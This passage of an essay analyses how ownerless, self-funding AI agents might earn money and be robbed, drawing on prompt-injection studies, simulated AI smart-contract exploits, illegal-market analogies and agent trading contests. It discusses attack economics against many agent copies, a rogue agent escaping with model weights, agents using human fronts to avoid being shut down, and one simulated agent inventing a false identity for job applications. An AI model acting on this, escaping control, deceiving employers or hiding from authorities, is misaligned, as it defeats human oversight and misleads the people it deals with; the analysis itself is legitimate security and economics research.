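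Hidden instructions still work on more recent models. Wang and Saxena cite successful attacks on GPT-5-class, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 models. They calculate that if ten agents read the same channel, one compromised agent could start an outbreak even among agents running on the most resistant leading model in a published test. For an outbreak to grow, each compromised agent must compromise more than one other on average, so the calculation implies a success rate of at least roughly 10 per cent per reader. But getting an agent to follow a planted instruction is easier than getting it to empty its wallet.

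### What an automated theft costs

The best cost figures come from attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain and pay it out according to fixed rules. A thief who finds a flaw in those rules may be able to withdraw other people's money. Researchers can copy a blockchain into a simulator, let an AI system attack the copy, and measure how much it would have stolen. All the results below come from such simulations, and none involved an agent's wallet.

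Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each model had up to eight tries per contract, and together they broke into 207. The models might have read about some of these thefts in training, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts that took place after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 broke into 13 of those 20 contracts and took a simulated $3.7 million.

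These contracts all had a flaw worth exploiting, but a thief would first have to find one. So on October 3, 2025, the researchers ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total. It found two flaws worth $3,694, for a profit of $218 before other expenses.

A real thief might not have made that much. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, someone else used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. The simulator also gave each agent a million coins to trade with. Most thieves do not have that much, though they can sometimes borrow large sums for a single transaction.

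Newer models do well when someone tells them where to look. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, gave agents 200 past cases and told them which function was flawed and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 took an average of 43.7 per cent of what the original attacker had taken, at $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 36.6 per cent at $0.37 per case. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most of the three, at $14.92 per case, but took only 20.2 per cent.

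Specialised software can also keep costs low. Allen and colleagues describe a system called A1 that looks for flaws by itself and tests each attack on a copy of the blockchain to see whether it makes a profit. *EvoPoC* (2026) reports how many tokens (the units of text that model sellers charge for) another system used on each contract. In fifteen of these cases it used 61,000 to 381,000 tokens, which would cost about $0.30 to $1.90 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. The best simulated take in each case ranged from nothing to $2.5 million.

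Agents did much worse in other tests. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents each had six hours to exploit each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The best agent had scored 61.1 per cent on a set of prepared exercises. On the real cases, agents often gave up after repeated failures or could not combine the loans, approvals and trades that the attack required. Agents may have done better on CyberChainBench partly because Huang and colleagues gave them hints and partly because its targets were easier.

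### The smallest balance worth attacking

A low price per attempt does not make theft cheap if most attempts fail or if the attack took a long time to develop. Suppose that a thief spends *D* developing an attack that works on *N* agents, and then tries it once on each. Each attempt costs *k* and has a chance *p* of emptying the wallet. The thief spends *D* + *Nk* in total. If every wallet holds *B*, the expected take is *NpB*. The thief breaks even when these are equal, so the smallest balance worth attacking is

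*B* = (*k* + *D*/*N*) / *p*

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time. The table gives the smallest balance worth attacking at each of two development costs.

| Agents the attack works on | Development costs $50,000 | Development costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,004 | $10,004 |
| 100 | $1,004 | $104 |
| 10,000 | $14 | $5 |

Nobody has measured these inputs for attacks on agents' wallets, but the table shows why a large population of copies is a better target than a single copy. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop is not worthwhile against one agent with $200, but it would be if it worked on about 510 such agents. If AI systems reduced the development cost to $5,000, about 51 would be enough.

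In one case that Xiao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many contracts that shared the same weakness. Agents that run on the same model and harness might also share weaknesses.

The smart-contract tests show how much it matters to know the weakness in advance. GPT-5 spent $1.22 per contract searching for unknown flaws and succeeded on 2 of 2,849. Without development costs, the formula puts the smallest balance worth attacking at $1,738. If the share of money taken in CyberChainBench stands in for *p*, the same formula gives about $5.50 for GPT-5.5 and $1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which were told where the flaw was. The tests used different models and contracts, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the value of a hint. But a thief who has found a weakness shared by thousands of agents is much closer to the position of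 the models that were told the flaw's location than to that of GPT-5.

The formula holds only if the attack keeps working until the thief has tried every agent. If the agents changed their behaviour after the first 200 attempts, the $50,000 development cost would be spread over only 200 agents, and the smallest balance worth attacking would rise from $14 to $504. *B* is what the wallet's contents would sell for, not their listed value.

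### Agents that fight back

An ownerless agent might be a skilled attacker itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers would have been dangerous to rob if they had held any money. An agent like that could look for weaknesses in its own software before a thief found them, or break into the thief's systems to get its money back. Fear of retaliation might deter some thieves. But the agent would have to identify the thief first, and after losing its money it might be unable to pay for the computing it needed to retaliate.

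A model that can break into software can't necessarily repair it. Huang and colleagues also asked models to fix flawed contracts. GPT-5.5's repairs blocked the original attack in 47.9 per cent of cases, but the contract still handled all legitimate transactions in only 23.4 per cent. An agent that repaired itself equally badly might block its customers as well as thieves.

An agent could also set traps, much as the Peraire-Bueno brothers used bait to exploit trading bots. It might leave a wallet that seemed easy to empty but cost the thief money, for example by getting the thief's software to buy a worthless token. If one in ten apparent victims is a trap that costs the thief $100, the average cost of an attempt rises by $10 and the chance of success falls from 50 to 45 per cent. For 10,000 agents, the smallest balance worth attacking then rises from $14 to about $38. To protect a $200 wallet,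 traps would have to be more common or cost the thief more.

Variety may protect agents better. If 10,000 agents were split into 100 groups of equal size, and a thief had to develop a separate $50,000 attack for each group, the smallest balance worth attacking would return to $1,004. But if the thief could adapt the first attack to each new group for $1,000, the smallest balance worth attacking would be only about $34. Agents that changed a few lines of their instructions would therefore gain little protection if an AI system could cheaply rewrite the attack to match.

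Wang and Saxena's experiment shows that a small change in wording can be enough for an attack to succeed. They replayed a 2013 tweet from a news agency's hacked account, which falsely reported that an explosion had injured Barack Obama. When the tweet named Obama, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold 96 per cent of the time. The model had apparently learned to recognise this hoax but had not become much better at judging new ones.

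Agents that changed only after a theft might also change too late, because an automated thief could approach thousands of them within minutes, before any had worked out what had happened and warned the rest. They would be safer if they differed from one another in advance or had a fixed spending limit. If an agent could send no more than $10 a day to unfamiliar addresses, a thief with the $14 break-even point would lose money on a single attempt. The thief could come back the next day, however, so the limit would help only if the agent noticed the first theft and blocked the recipient.

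### Who would have the better model?

Thieves can afford stronger models more easily than most of their victims. A thief pays for the model only during an attack, and can spread the cost of preparing the attack over many victims. An agent has to check every message that might be a trick. The hypothetical agent that clears $50 a month would spend its entire surplus if it used a stronger model to check 1,000 messages from strangers at five cents each. It could save money by using a cheap model for routine messages and a stronger one only for payments, but a thief could then try to manipulate the cheap model first.

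Copies of an agent could share the cost of defence. If 10,000 of them contributed $5 each, they could spend as much on security as the thief in the example spent on the attack. They would need to trust whichever agent held the money and distributed the new software, and any flaw in that software would expose all of them at once.

Developers usually train commercial models to refuse to help with theft, which favours the agent. The agent can openly ask a leading model whether a message looks like fraud, while a thief has to hide the purpose of the request. Hiding it would be easy for some attacks, since a fake product description does not look criminal, and a thief could present a smart-contract attack as a security test on a simulated blockchain, which is what the researchers in these studies were running.

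A thief could also use an open model, which anyone can download and retrain not to refuse. In Huang and colleagues' tests, open models did worse than the best commercial ones. But DeepSeek V4 Pro came close, taking a share of the money 84 per cent as large as GPT-5.5's for less than a sixth of the cost. Other open models did much worse. GLM-5.1 took 24.9 per cent and Kimi K2.6 only 3.6 per cent. A thief who chose the right open model would lose little by avoiding commercial ones. An ownerless agent could run the same model, but the thief would choose when and how to attack, and could fail many times in rehearsal without losing a wallet.

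A neglected agent would probably be at a serious disadvantage, because nobody would upgrade its model as thieves' models improved. But a rogue agent that had escaped with the weights of a leading model might be more capable than nearly any thief, as long as it could pay for the computing power to run that model.

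## How do people who cannot call the police keep what they earn?

Drug dealers, migrants who work without papers, and cybercriminals earn money that they cannot safely ask the police to protect. Robbers and cheats take some of it, but illegal markets still bring in billions of dollars a year. People in these markets have found substitutes for the law, and an ownerless agent could use some of them too.

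### Does losing recourse lead to more robbery?

Much of the research on robberies of drug dealers relies on interviews. In St Louis, Missouri, criminologists interviewed 20 active dealers who reported a recent robbery, all African-American men or boys aged 16 to 54. The dealers described retaliation as a way to recover their goods, protect their reputation and get revenge. Researchers writing for Transforming Society, an academic publisher's blog, spent three years interviewing robbers and their victims in Glasgow and the west of Scotland. Dealers there carried weapons and answered robbery with violence because they could not call the police or claim on insurance.

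These interviews show how victims respond to robberies, but they don't measure how often robberies happen. The St Louis researchers interviewed only victims who were still in business, so the sample would have excluded any dealer ruined by a robbery.

Undocumented migrants are a closer match for an agent that does honest work. Fussell, in *The Deportation Threat Dynamic and Victimization of Latino Migrants*, studied New Orleans in 2007 and 2008, during the construction boom after Hurricane Katrina. Latino migrants who sought day labour were more likely than others to suffer wage theft (an employer withholding pay they had earned), but no more likely to suffer other crimes. Day labourers often work for strangers and get paid afterwards, if at all. An agent that takes small jobs online would be in much the same position.

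Employers and criminals in New Orleans chose victims who looked like Latino migrants, assuming that they had no papers and would not go to the police. Some of these guesses must have been wrong, but the offenders acted on them anyway. Thieves and fraudsters might likewise target AI agents that merely look ownerless, even without a reliable way to tell whether an agent has an owner.

A US programme called Secure Communities gives a rough measure of how much being able to call the police protects people. It gave immigration authorities the fingerprints of people local police had arrested. Hispanic residents then reported fewer crimes, while crimes against them rose by an estimated 16 per cent, or about 1.3 million extra crimes in two years. Many Hispanic residents were citizens with nothing to fear from the programme, so the increase may have been concentrated among the others. If a quarter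 of the group suffered all the extra crimes, and had previously faced the same risk as the rest, its risk rose by 64 per cent.

An increase of that size would raise a loss rate of 1 per cent a month to 1.64 per cent. This is serious, but small compared with the uncertainty about the loss rate itself, since the known thefts from agents are consistent with anything from 0.01 to 2 per cent a month. The comparison is also loose, because frightened residents, unlike an ownerless agent, could still call the police in an emergency. But people who hold their own cryptocurrency get so little help that an agent has less protection to lose than those residents had.

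### How much do cybercriminals cheat one another?

In the 2000s, criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools in open chat channels. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) argues that cheating made these channels a poor place to do business. Buyers could not check the goods before paying or reverse a payment afterwards, and cheating sellers, known as "rippers", could return under a new nickname after being caught. The paper treats losses to rippers as a tax on every purchase.

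Suppose that goods cost *P*, are worth *V* to the buyer if they arrive, and never arrive from a share *q* of sellers. The buyer breaks even on average when

(1 − *q*) × *V* = *P*, or *q* = 1 − *P*/*V*

Herley and Florêncio give the example of a stolen card number that sells for $3.50 and lets the buyer commit $35 of fraud. At those prices, a buyer could double their money even if 80 per cent of sellers cheated. The 80 per cent is an illustration, because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale. One of those studies found that 22 per cent of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that real card numbers pass.

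Criminals could tolerate so much cheating because the goods were worth ten times their price. An agent that paid $10 for computing worth $12 to it would lose money on average if more than about 17 per cent of sellers cheated.

Cheating continues on more organised sites. Sophos' *Cybercriminals Scam Each Other Out of Millions of Dollars* (2022) examined about 600 scams over 12 months on three criminal forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. The victims lost more than $2.5 million, or about $4,200 per scam, with claims ranging from $2 to $160,000. Prominent ransomware groups were among those involved. These figures do not show what share of trades ended in fraud, because the forums' total turnover is unknown. Sophos also relied heavily on complaints, which leave out victims who did not come forward.

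All three forums have arbitration rooms where members bring claims against one another. Arbitrators cannot imprison anyone, and some of the accused disappear, but losing access to a forum can be expensive for a seller who depends on it. A claimant needs an account and evidence but not a legal identity, so an agent could in principle bring a case. However, it would have to reveal a good deal about itself, and Sophos points out that police can learn a lot from the evidence criminals submit.

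### Illegal markets still earn large sums

Herley and Florêncio warned against estimating criminal income from asking prices, because many of the goods on offer never sold or did not exist. More recent estimates count cryptocurrency that reached wallets linked to criminals.

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that they received $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than the year before, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* adds that the total will probably approach or exceed $900 million as more payments come to light. Its rival TRM Labs estimates about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). The groups took $1.25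 billion in 2023, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware Extortion* (2025).

Darknet markets are websites, hidden from ordinary search engines, that mostly sell drugs. Chainalysis counted $2.6 billion flowing to them in 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026). TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that Russian-language markets alone took in $1.6 billion, up from $1.3 billion in 2024.

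These totals are strong evidence that trade can survive without courts, but weaker evidence about any one trader's chances, because they measure revenue before costs and do not show how many people shared it or went broke. Ransomware is also a poor model for honest work, since the money comes from threats.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller delivers. Chinese-language "guarantee" services, many on the messaging app Telegram, do this for money launderers and scammers. TRM Labs estimates that their turnover was more than $103 billion in 2025, up from about $123 million in 2020. On a different measure, Chainalysis attributes $16.1 billion of laundering in 2025 to Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Even the lower figure suggests that criminals will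 entrust large sums to private intermediaries.

The services have also been hard to suppress. In May 2025 the US Treasury named Huione Group, the owner of the largest service, as a money-laundering concern, and Telegram then removed channels belonging to two big markets. Much of the business moved to a rival, Tudou, and one of the removed markets, Xinbi, soon reappeared.

An ownerless agent would not need an intermediary for some trades. If both sides are trading tokens on the same blockchain, a smart contract can ensure that either both transfers happen or neither does. A program can also release payment when a file matches an agreed digital fingerprint, or when software passes a set of tests. But it cannot check the quality of a translation or a consultant's advice.

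Someone has to judge such work. A common design gives one key each to the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator, and any two of them can release the money. The arbitrator cannot steal it alone, but could take a bribe from either side. On a $20 job, a careful human review would probably cost more than the amount in dispute. An AI arbitrator would be cheaper, but a dishonest seller could hide a prompt injection in the work it submitted.

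Another design needs no judge. Both sides lock up a deposit, and the program destroys all the locked money unless they agree on how to divide it. If one side tries to cheat and the other refuses to agree, both lose money. Suppose a customer has locked up a $50 payment and each side has added a $50 deposit. If the customer offers only $20 for the finished work, an agent that refuses loses its deposit and gets paid nothing. An agent with a hosting bill due tomorrow would probably accept, and a customer who knew about the bill could exploit it.

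Splitting the job may work better. If the customer pays $5 after each tenth of a $50 job, the agent never has more than $5 of unpaid work at risk. This only works if the extra transaction fees are small and the work can be divided into parts that are useful on their own.

### When the escrow holder runs away

Users of darknet markets often leave money in wallets that the market controls. In an exit scam, the operators shut down the site and keep that money. Abacus Market, then the largest Western darknet market that accepted bitcoin, probably ended this way in July 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*. Its sales over almost four years probably totaled $300 million to $400 million, including nearly $100 million in bitcoin.

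Users began reporting withdrawal problems in late June. The administrator blamed a cyberattack and a rush of new customers. Few people believed him, and average daily deposits fell from $230,000 to $13,000. An agent that followed the same forum might also have stopped making deposits, but it could not have recovered its earlier ones.

Nobody has published the total loss. If the operators kept every deposit made from June 1 to June 27, they took about $6.2 million, or roughly 6 per cent of the market's lifetime bitcoin sales. The figure could be lower, because sellers withdrew some of that money in time, or higher, because others had left older balances in place. Police may instead have secretly seized the site. They have sometimes closed a market without announcing it, so that users would assume an exit scam while investigators pursued the sellers.

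An operator's incentive to stay honest depends on how long the business is likely to last. If it earns *m* a month, expects to stay open for *n* more months and holds *D* in deposits, then honesty pays when

*m* × *n* > *D*

An operator that earns $200,000 a month and holds $2 million in customers' deposits makes more by staying honest than by stealing them only if it expects more than ten further months of business. Police had seized Archetyp Market, a rival of Abacus, in mid-June. The seizure sent new customers to Abacus, which increased its deposits and gave it a record month, but it also made Abacus a more obvious target for police and shortened the time it could expect to stay in business.

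Russian-language markets face much less pressure from the police, and their operators tend to behave better. Of nearly 20 active in 2024, only four closed that year, according to CryptoSlate's *Russian darknet dominated crypto drug trade in 2024 with $1.65 billion transactions*, and operators often let users withdraw their money before closing. This fits the inequality, but it does not prove that policing causes exit scams, because the markets differ in other ways too. For an ownerless agent, the safest partner may be one that expects to be in business for years and holds very little of the agent's money.

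### Repeated dealing and reputation

Criminals who find an honest supplier tend to keep using that supplier. Herley and Florêncio argue that this split the underground economy in two. Established gangs dealt with partners they knew and avoided most of the cheating, while newcomers had to trade with strangers and lost money to cheats, known as rippers. An agent could follow the gangs' strategy by keeping one hosting company for years. It would still lose money on its first few bad choices, and it might then stay with an expensive supplier because finding another would be risky.

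Unlike people, an agent that can copy itself can have a copy write its software or check its accounts instead of hiring a stranger. The copies would still have to buy computing from someone else, and a thief who hijacked one copy could use it to deceive the rest.

Reputation gives strangers the benefits of repeated dealing. A seller with hundreds of good reviews can attract more customers or charge more, and would lose that income by cheating. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus* describes a seller's reputation as decisive for long-term success in a market without consumer protection.

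This works only if a bad reputation is hard to shed. When traders can freely change nicknames, customers have to treat every newcomer as a possible cheat. An agent can at least prove that it is the same trader as last year by signing messages with the same key, and it could take that proof to a new marketplace if the old one closed. A thief who stole the key would get the reputation along with the money.

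Reputation is more complicated for an agent that runs as many copies. If a thousand copies trade under one name, a single compromised copy can ruin that name for all of them. If each uses its own name, each has to start with no record, and customers might doubt that they are really separate, since copies with the same model and instructions can be expected to behave alike.

A good reputation also protects an agent's customers more than it protects the agent. Many customers have no public rating to lose, so a complaint from an unpaid agent would do them little harm. Cheats can respond with false complaints, which Herley and Florêncio note are profitable for rippers because they drive honest competitors away. A long public record under one name also makes an agent easier for both customers and predators to find.

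### Retaliation and paid protection

A dealer who beats up a robber may recover some money, but the main benefit is deterring other robbers who hear about it. Many sellers on Russian-language darknet markets hide drugs in public places and send the buyer directions, and couriers and passers-by sometimes steal the packages. Some sellers therefore hire enforcers, known as "athletes", to watch the hiding places and threaten or attack suspected thieves, according to TRM Labs.

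An agent would find it hard to copy this, because it may know a thief who empties its wallet only by a blockchain address, whereas a street robber may live a few blocks away. The agent could publish the address and ask other traders to refuse the money, but the thief could move the money to a new address within minutes. If the agent hired someone to threaten a suspect, it might accuse the wrong person, and it would commit a crime and give the authorities a much stronger reason to shut it down.

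Instead of retaliating, dealers may negotiate, avoid people who have cheated them, or put up with the loss. An agent could do all of these. The St Louis researchers suggested that police could also reduce the violence by assuring dealers that they could report a robbery without being punished for selling drugs. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could similarly remove one of an agent's main reasons to keep quiet by assuring it that they would not freeze its wallet because it had reported a theft.

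Paid protection could suit agents better than revenge. For example, a service could screen an agent's payments for signs of fraud. If the agent keeps $200 in its wallet and has a 2 per cent chance of losing it each month, its expected loss is $4 a month. Screening that prevented three-quarters of thefts would save it $3 a month, plus the value of avoiding being unable to pay its bills. No human guard would work for $3 a month, but an automated service with 10,000 such customers could collect up to $30,000 a month.

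A service strong enough to protect an agent may also be able to rob it, so the agent should never give the service its only key. It could use a wallet that needs both the agent's signature and the service's, so that the service can block a payment but cannot make one alone. The service might then demand extra money before signing. To limit that threat, the wallet could let the agent make payments with only its own signature after a delay of, say, 30 days. Most agents with little money could not wait that long unless they had paid for their computing in advance.

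### Fronts

People who cannot open an account or sign a contract often get someone else to do it. Drug cartels, for example, pay professional launderers a commission to move their cash. A front could do more for an ownerless agent, because the agent's business might be lawful. The front could open an exchange account, rent servers, invoice customers and sue any who didn't pay. If a thief emptied the account, the front could go to the police as the victim.

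The front could also keep the money. The agent could not sue. It could only threaten to stop paying fees or to expose the arrangement, and exposure might hurt the agent more than the front. The same inequality applies as for a darknet market. If the front earns $10 a month and expects the arrangement to last another year, it would lose $120 by stealing, so the agent should leave less than $120 in its hands. If the front expects the agent to fail next month, even $20 is too much to leave with it.

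Using several fronts reduces the loss from any one theft, but each front wants a fee and is another person who could report the agent. The fee would also have to cover the front's own risks. For example, a bank might close the account, or the tax authorities might bill the front for the agent's earnings. A company without members would avoid dependence on one person, if courts accepted such a company.

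Fronts for owned businesses behave better partly because the owner can take them to court. Among criminals, fear of violence often has the same effect. An ownerless agent would have neither protection, so it could safely use a front only for small sums and only while the front expected to keep earning from it.

### Where agents differ from people

A robber who confronts a drug dealer might get shot. That risk keeps some robbers away and limits how many dealers one robber can attack in a week. Someone who sends fraudulent messages to agents faces no physical danger and can send thousands in an afternoon. Agents may therefore be robbed more often than dealers, though the worst outcome is less terrible for an agent because it cannot be injured.

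A robbed agent might also recover in ways that a person could not. If someone has kept a backup and there is money in another wallet, a fresh copy can take over the same day. But copies share weaknesses more than human dealers do, so a trick that empties one copy's wallet may soon empty the rest.

People can usually survive a month of poor earnings. A day labourer whose employer refuses to pay him might borrow from a relative, eat cheaply and look for work the next morning. But an agent that cannot pay for its server may stop running within hours, and it has few people to borrow from.

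The biggest difference between ownerless agents and darknet sellers may be in what they can charge. No darknet seller has legal recourse, and buyers have no lawful seller to turn to, so the sellers can all charge more to cover robbery and fraud. An ownerless agent selling translations would compete with companies and owned agents that can sue customers who do not pay, so it would lose business if it raised its prices to cover theft. Day labourers who go unpaid have a similar problem, because they compete for work with people who can safely complain. Like them, the agent would have to bear most of its losses itself.

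## How much can an agent earn by honest trading?

The less an agent earns, the less theft it takes to bankrupt it. Most published data on what agents earn come from trading on financial markets, because exchanges record every trade. The agents in those records have mostly lost money, even without theft.

### Trading contests

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that the first season began on October 18, 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each started with $10,000 in real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received prices and other figures for six cryptocurrencies every two or three minutes, but no news, and could then open, hold or close a position. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let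 a trader bet on a rise or fall in price with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses.

Six AI models trading cryptocurrency in a contest lost 28 per cent of their combined money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max made $2,232 and DeepSeek made $489, while Claude Sonnet lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267. Bitcoin ended the contest close to its starting price, so only Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek did better than someone who bought bitcoin and held it.

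Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, which made up nearly a quarter of its total loss. In trial runs before the contest, Nof1 had found that the models kept taking profits that were smaller than the fees.

Later tests covered other markets. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a season of Alpha Arena in which eight models traded US tech stocks in four contests. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models real money to bet on events such as sports championships and the weather. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on ten models that traded mainly currencies at live prices, though perhaps not with real money. The 3,505 agents on DX Terminal Pro traded their users' ether for 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble.

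| Test | Length | Starting money | Return | Finished in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days | $10,000 per model | +22% to −63% | 2 of 6 models |
| Alpha Arena, US tech stocks | 2 weeks | $10,000 per model in each contest | About −33% overall | 6 of 32 results |
| Prediction Arena, on the Kalshi exchange | 57 days | $10,000 per model | −16.0% to −30.8% | 0 of 6 models |
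| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | Users' own deposits | −51% for the median agent | 16.2% of agents |
| HKU currency test | 6 weeks | $100,000 per model | +9.9% to −15.1% | At least 3 of 10 models |

At most six of the 32 results can have beaten holding the tech stocks, unless those stocks fell during the contests. On Kalshi, all six models did worse than they would have by leaving the money in cash. The same models did better on Polymarket, a rival exchange, but still lost an average of 1.1 per cent there in about a month.

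DX Terminal Pro charged a deliberately high fee of 2.3 per cent per trade, so buying a token and selling it again at the same price cost about 4.6 per cent. On roughly $20 million of trades, the fees would come to about $460,000, or $130 per agent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* also covers a second group of agents, which the same company ran from June to August 2026. These agents paid much lower fees and traded mostly with simulated money, but they still lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after them. In one week in August, 15 per cent of them were in profit, compared with 53 per cent of human traders with accounts of similar size.

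A better model might not have helped. The company replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no reliable difference in the quality of their decisions. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that "LLMs can’t really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them to have a chance.

### Why a few good weeks prove little

Some agents made money in Alpha Arena's first season, but the contest was too short to show whether they were skilled or lucky. On October 27, nine days in, Qwen and DeepSeek had roughly doubled their money. A week later, Qwen had lost most of that gain and DeepSeek nearly all of it. If the contest had ended on October 27, both models would have looked like very good traders. Nof1, which ran the contest, warned that early successes might be luck.

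A contest with enough entrants will usually have at least one that makes a profit, even if none of them has any skill. In the tech-stock season, 19 per cent of results were profitable. If each of eight models had an independent 19 per cent chance of making a profit, at least one would make a profit 81 per cent of the time. Business Standard cites a blog that tracked 11 such contests and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

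A rough calculation shows how long a proper test would take. Suppose that an agent beats the market by an average of *m* percentage points a month, and that its monthly results vary around this average with a standard deviation of *s* points. After *n* months, the uncertainty in its measured average is about *s*/√*n*. To be reasonably confident that the agent has any skill, the average should be at least twice that uncertainty, which requires

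*n* ≥ (2*s*/*m*)²

If *m* is 1 point and *s* is 5 points, the test takes 100 months. If the agent trades with borrowed money and *s* is 20 points, the test takes 1,600 months, or 133 years.

Replaying past markets is faster. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on three periods of the US stock market in 91 runs, showing them each headline only after its original publication time. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the gap between the best and worst models was only 8.7 points.

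Wang then estimated how much of each return came from general market movements or from favouring broad types of stock, such as recent winners, and how much might reflect skill at choosing stocks. Market movements and stock types together accounted for 78 per cent of the return in the median run. No run showed a statistically significant sign of skill, and the agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The models were small or mid-sized, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

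Apparent successes have other explanations too. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 14.4 per cent. But fixed backup rules, not a language model, were making the account's trading decisions, and its largest fall from a peak was bigger than the fund's. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an agent that made about 7 per cent in 30 days with simulated money, against 4.5 per cent for the index, after its owner had repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. The same article mentions a viral claim of a 5,860 per cent return in two days, which turned out to be impossible. Similar posts led readers to malware, so an agent searching for trading tips could be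 robbed.

Even a skilled trader earns little on a small balance. An agent that reliably made 1 per cent a month would earn $2 on a $200 wallet, and would need $5,000 to cover running costs of $50 a month. An agent that supports itself by trading therefore has to expose more money than one that sells its work and spends the income on computing as it arrives, and the larger wallet is a much better target for a thief.

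### Selling work

An agent that sells its work needs little money to start, but it has to find customers. Conway, the platform whose developers claimed to have built a self-funding AI, has published the Automaton, a template for such an agent. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the program regularly checks its wallet, spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. A related service, Conway Cloud, sells servers and model use for stablecoins and requires no account or proof of identity.

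This is close to what an ownerless agent would need, but it only lets the agent pay for computing, and the agent still has to earn the money. Christopher wrote in February 2026 that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale. No independent record of an Automaton's profits seems to have appeared since.

Freelance work is an obvious source of income. Qu and colleagues cite a test called the Remote Labor Index, in which even leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. At that rate, an agent paid $100 for each success would earn an average of $2.50 per attempt, so it would lose money if an attempt cost more than that. The agents in the test used 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. If they succeeded 20 per cent of the time, they could spend up to $20 per attempt without losing money. But they would still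 fail four customers out of five, and few customers would hire them again.

Simple work can be cheap to produce but pays very little. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents per post. The agent that a journalist hired through iLands charged $8 for its commission. If an agent costs $50 a month to run, it would need at least seven customers at that price to cover that.

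The most detailed account of an agent's income and spending is an anecdote. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a samiopenlife blog post, is presented as the work of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. Nobody has verified the figures, and a person may have written some or all of the post. The agent reports earning $50 in its second week for building a bot, and nothing afterwards. One publishing site banned it and another suspended it, both without explanation. A marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and a second marketplace brought it no customers.

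On these figures, the agent earned about $19 a month and spent $900. It would have lost money even if it had cut its spending by 95 per cent. Much of the spending went on essays and other projects that nobody had agreed to pay for, so a more businesslike agent might have done better. An ownerless agent could lose more money from bans like these, which cut off its access to customers, than a thief could take from its wallet.

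Another anecdote comes from simulated runs that Paras Chopra describes in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*. He told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" or die when they ran out of tokens for model use. One started with 10,000 tokens and the other with 1 million. To keep them off the real internet, he had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, invent the websites, search results and emails they saw. Neither agent earned anything.

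The agent with 10,000 tokens used many of them reasoning about its limited budget, and it refused to cheat. The other signed up for small online jobs and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, but nobody approved them. Not all of its efforts were honest, because it also invented a name, address and work history for job applications.

The experiment is weak evidence about real earnings, because a model simulated the customers. Chopra also stopped the better-funded agent after 50 turns, while it was still waiting for replies, and both agents suspected that they were in a simulation. The terms were also harsh, since an agent had to earn $100 for every extra million tokens, 20 times the illustrative $5 price used earlier for attacks on smart contracts.

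### Selling tokens and attracting attention

Some agents get money from speculators instead of customers. On Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, create successor agents, and issue tokens to pay for their computing. Hu and Fangting cite a study of the system in which some agents survived and others died out under market pressure. Token sales can therefore keep an agent running for a time. But buyers usually hope to resell the tokens at a higher price, so the income is likely to stop when they lose interest.

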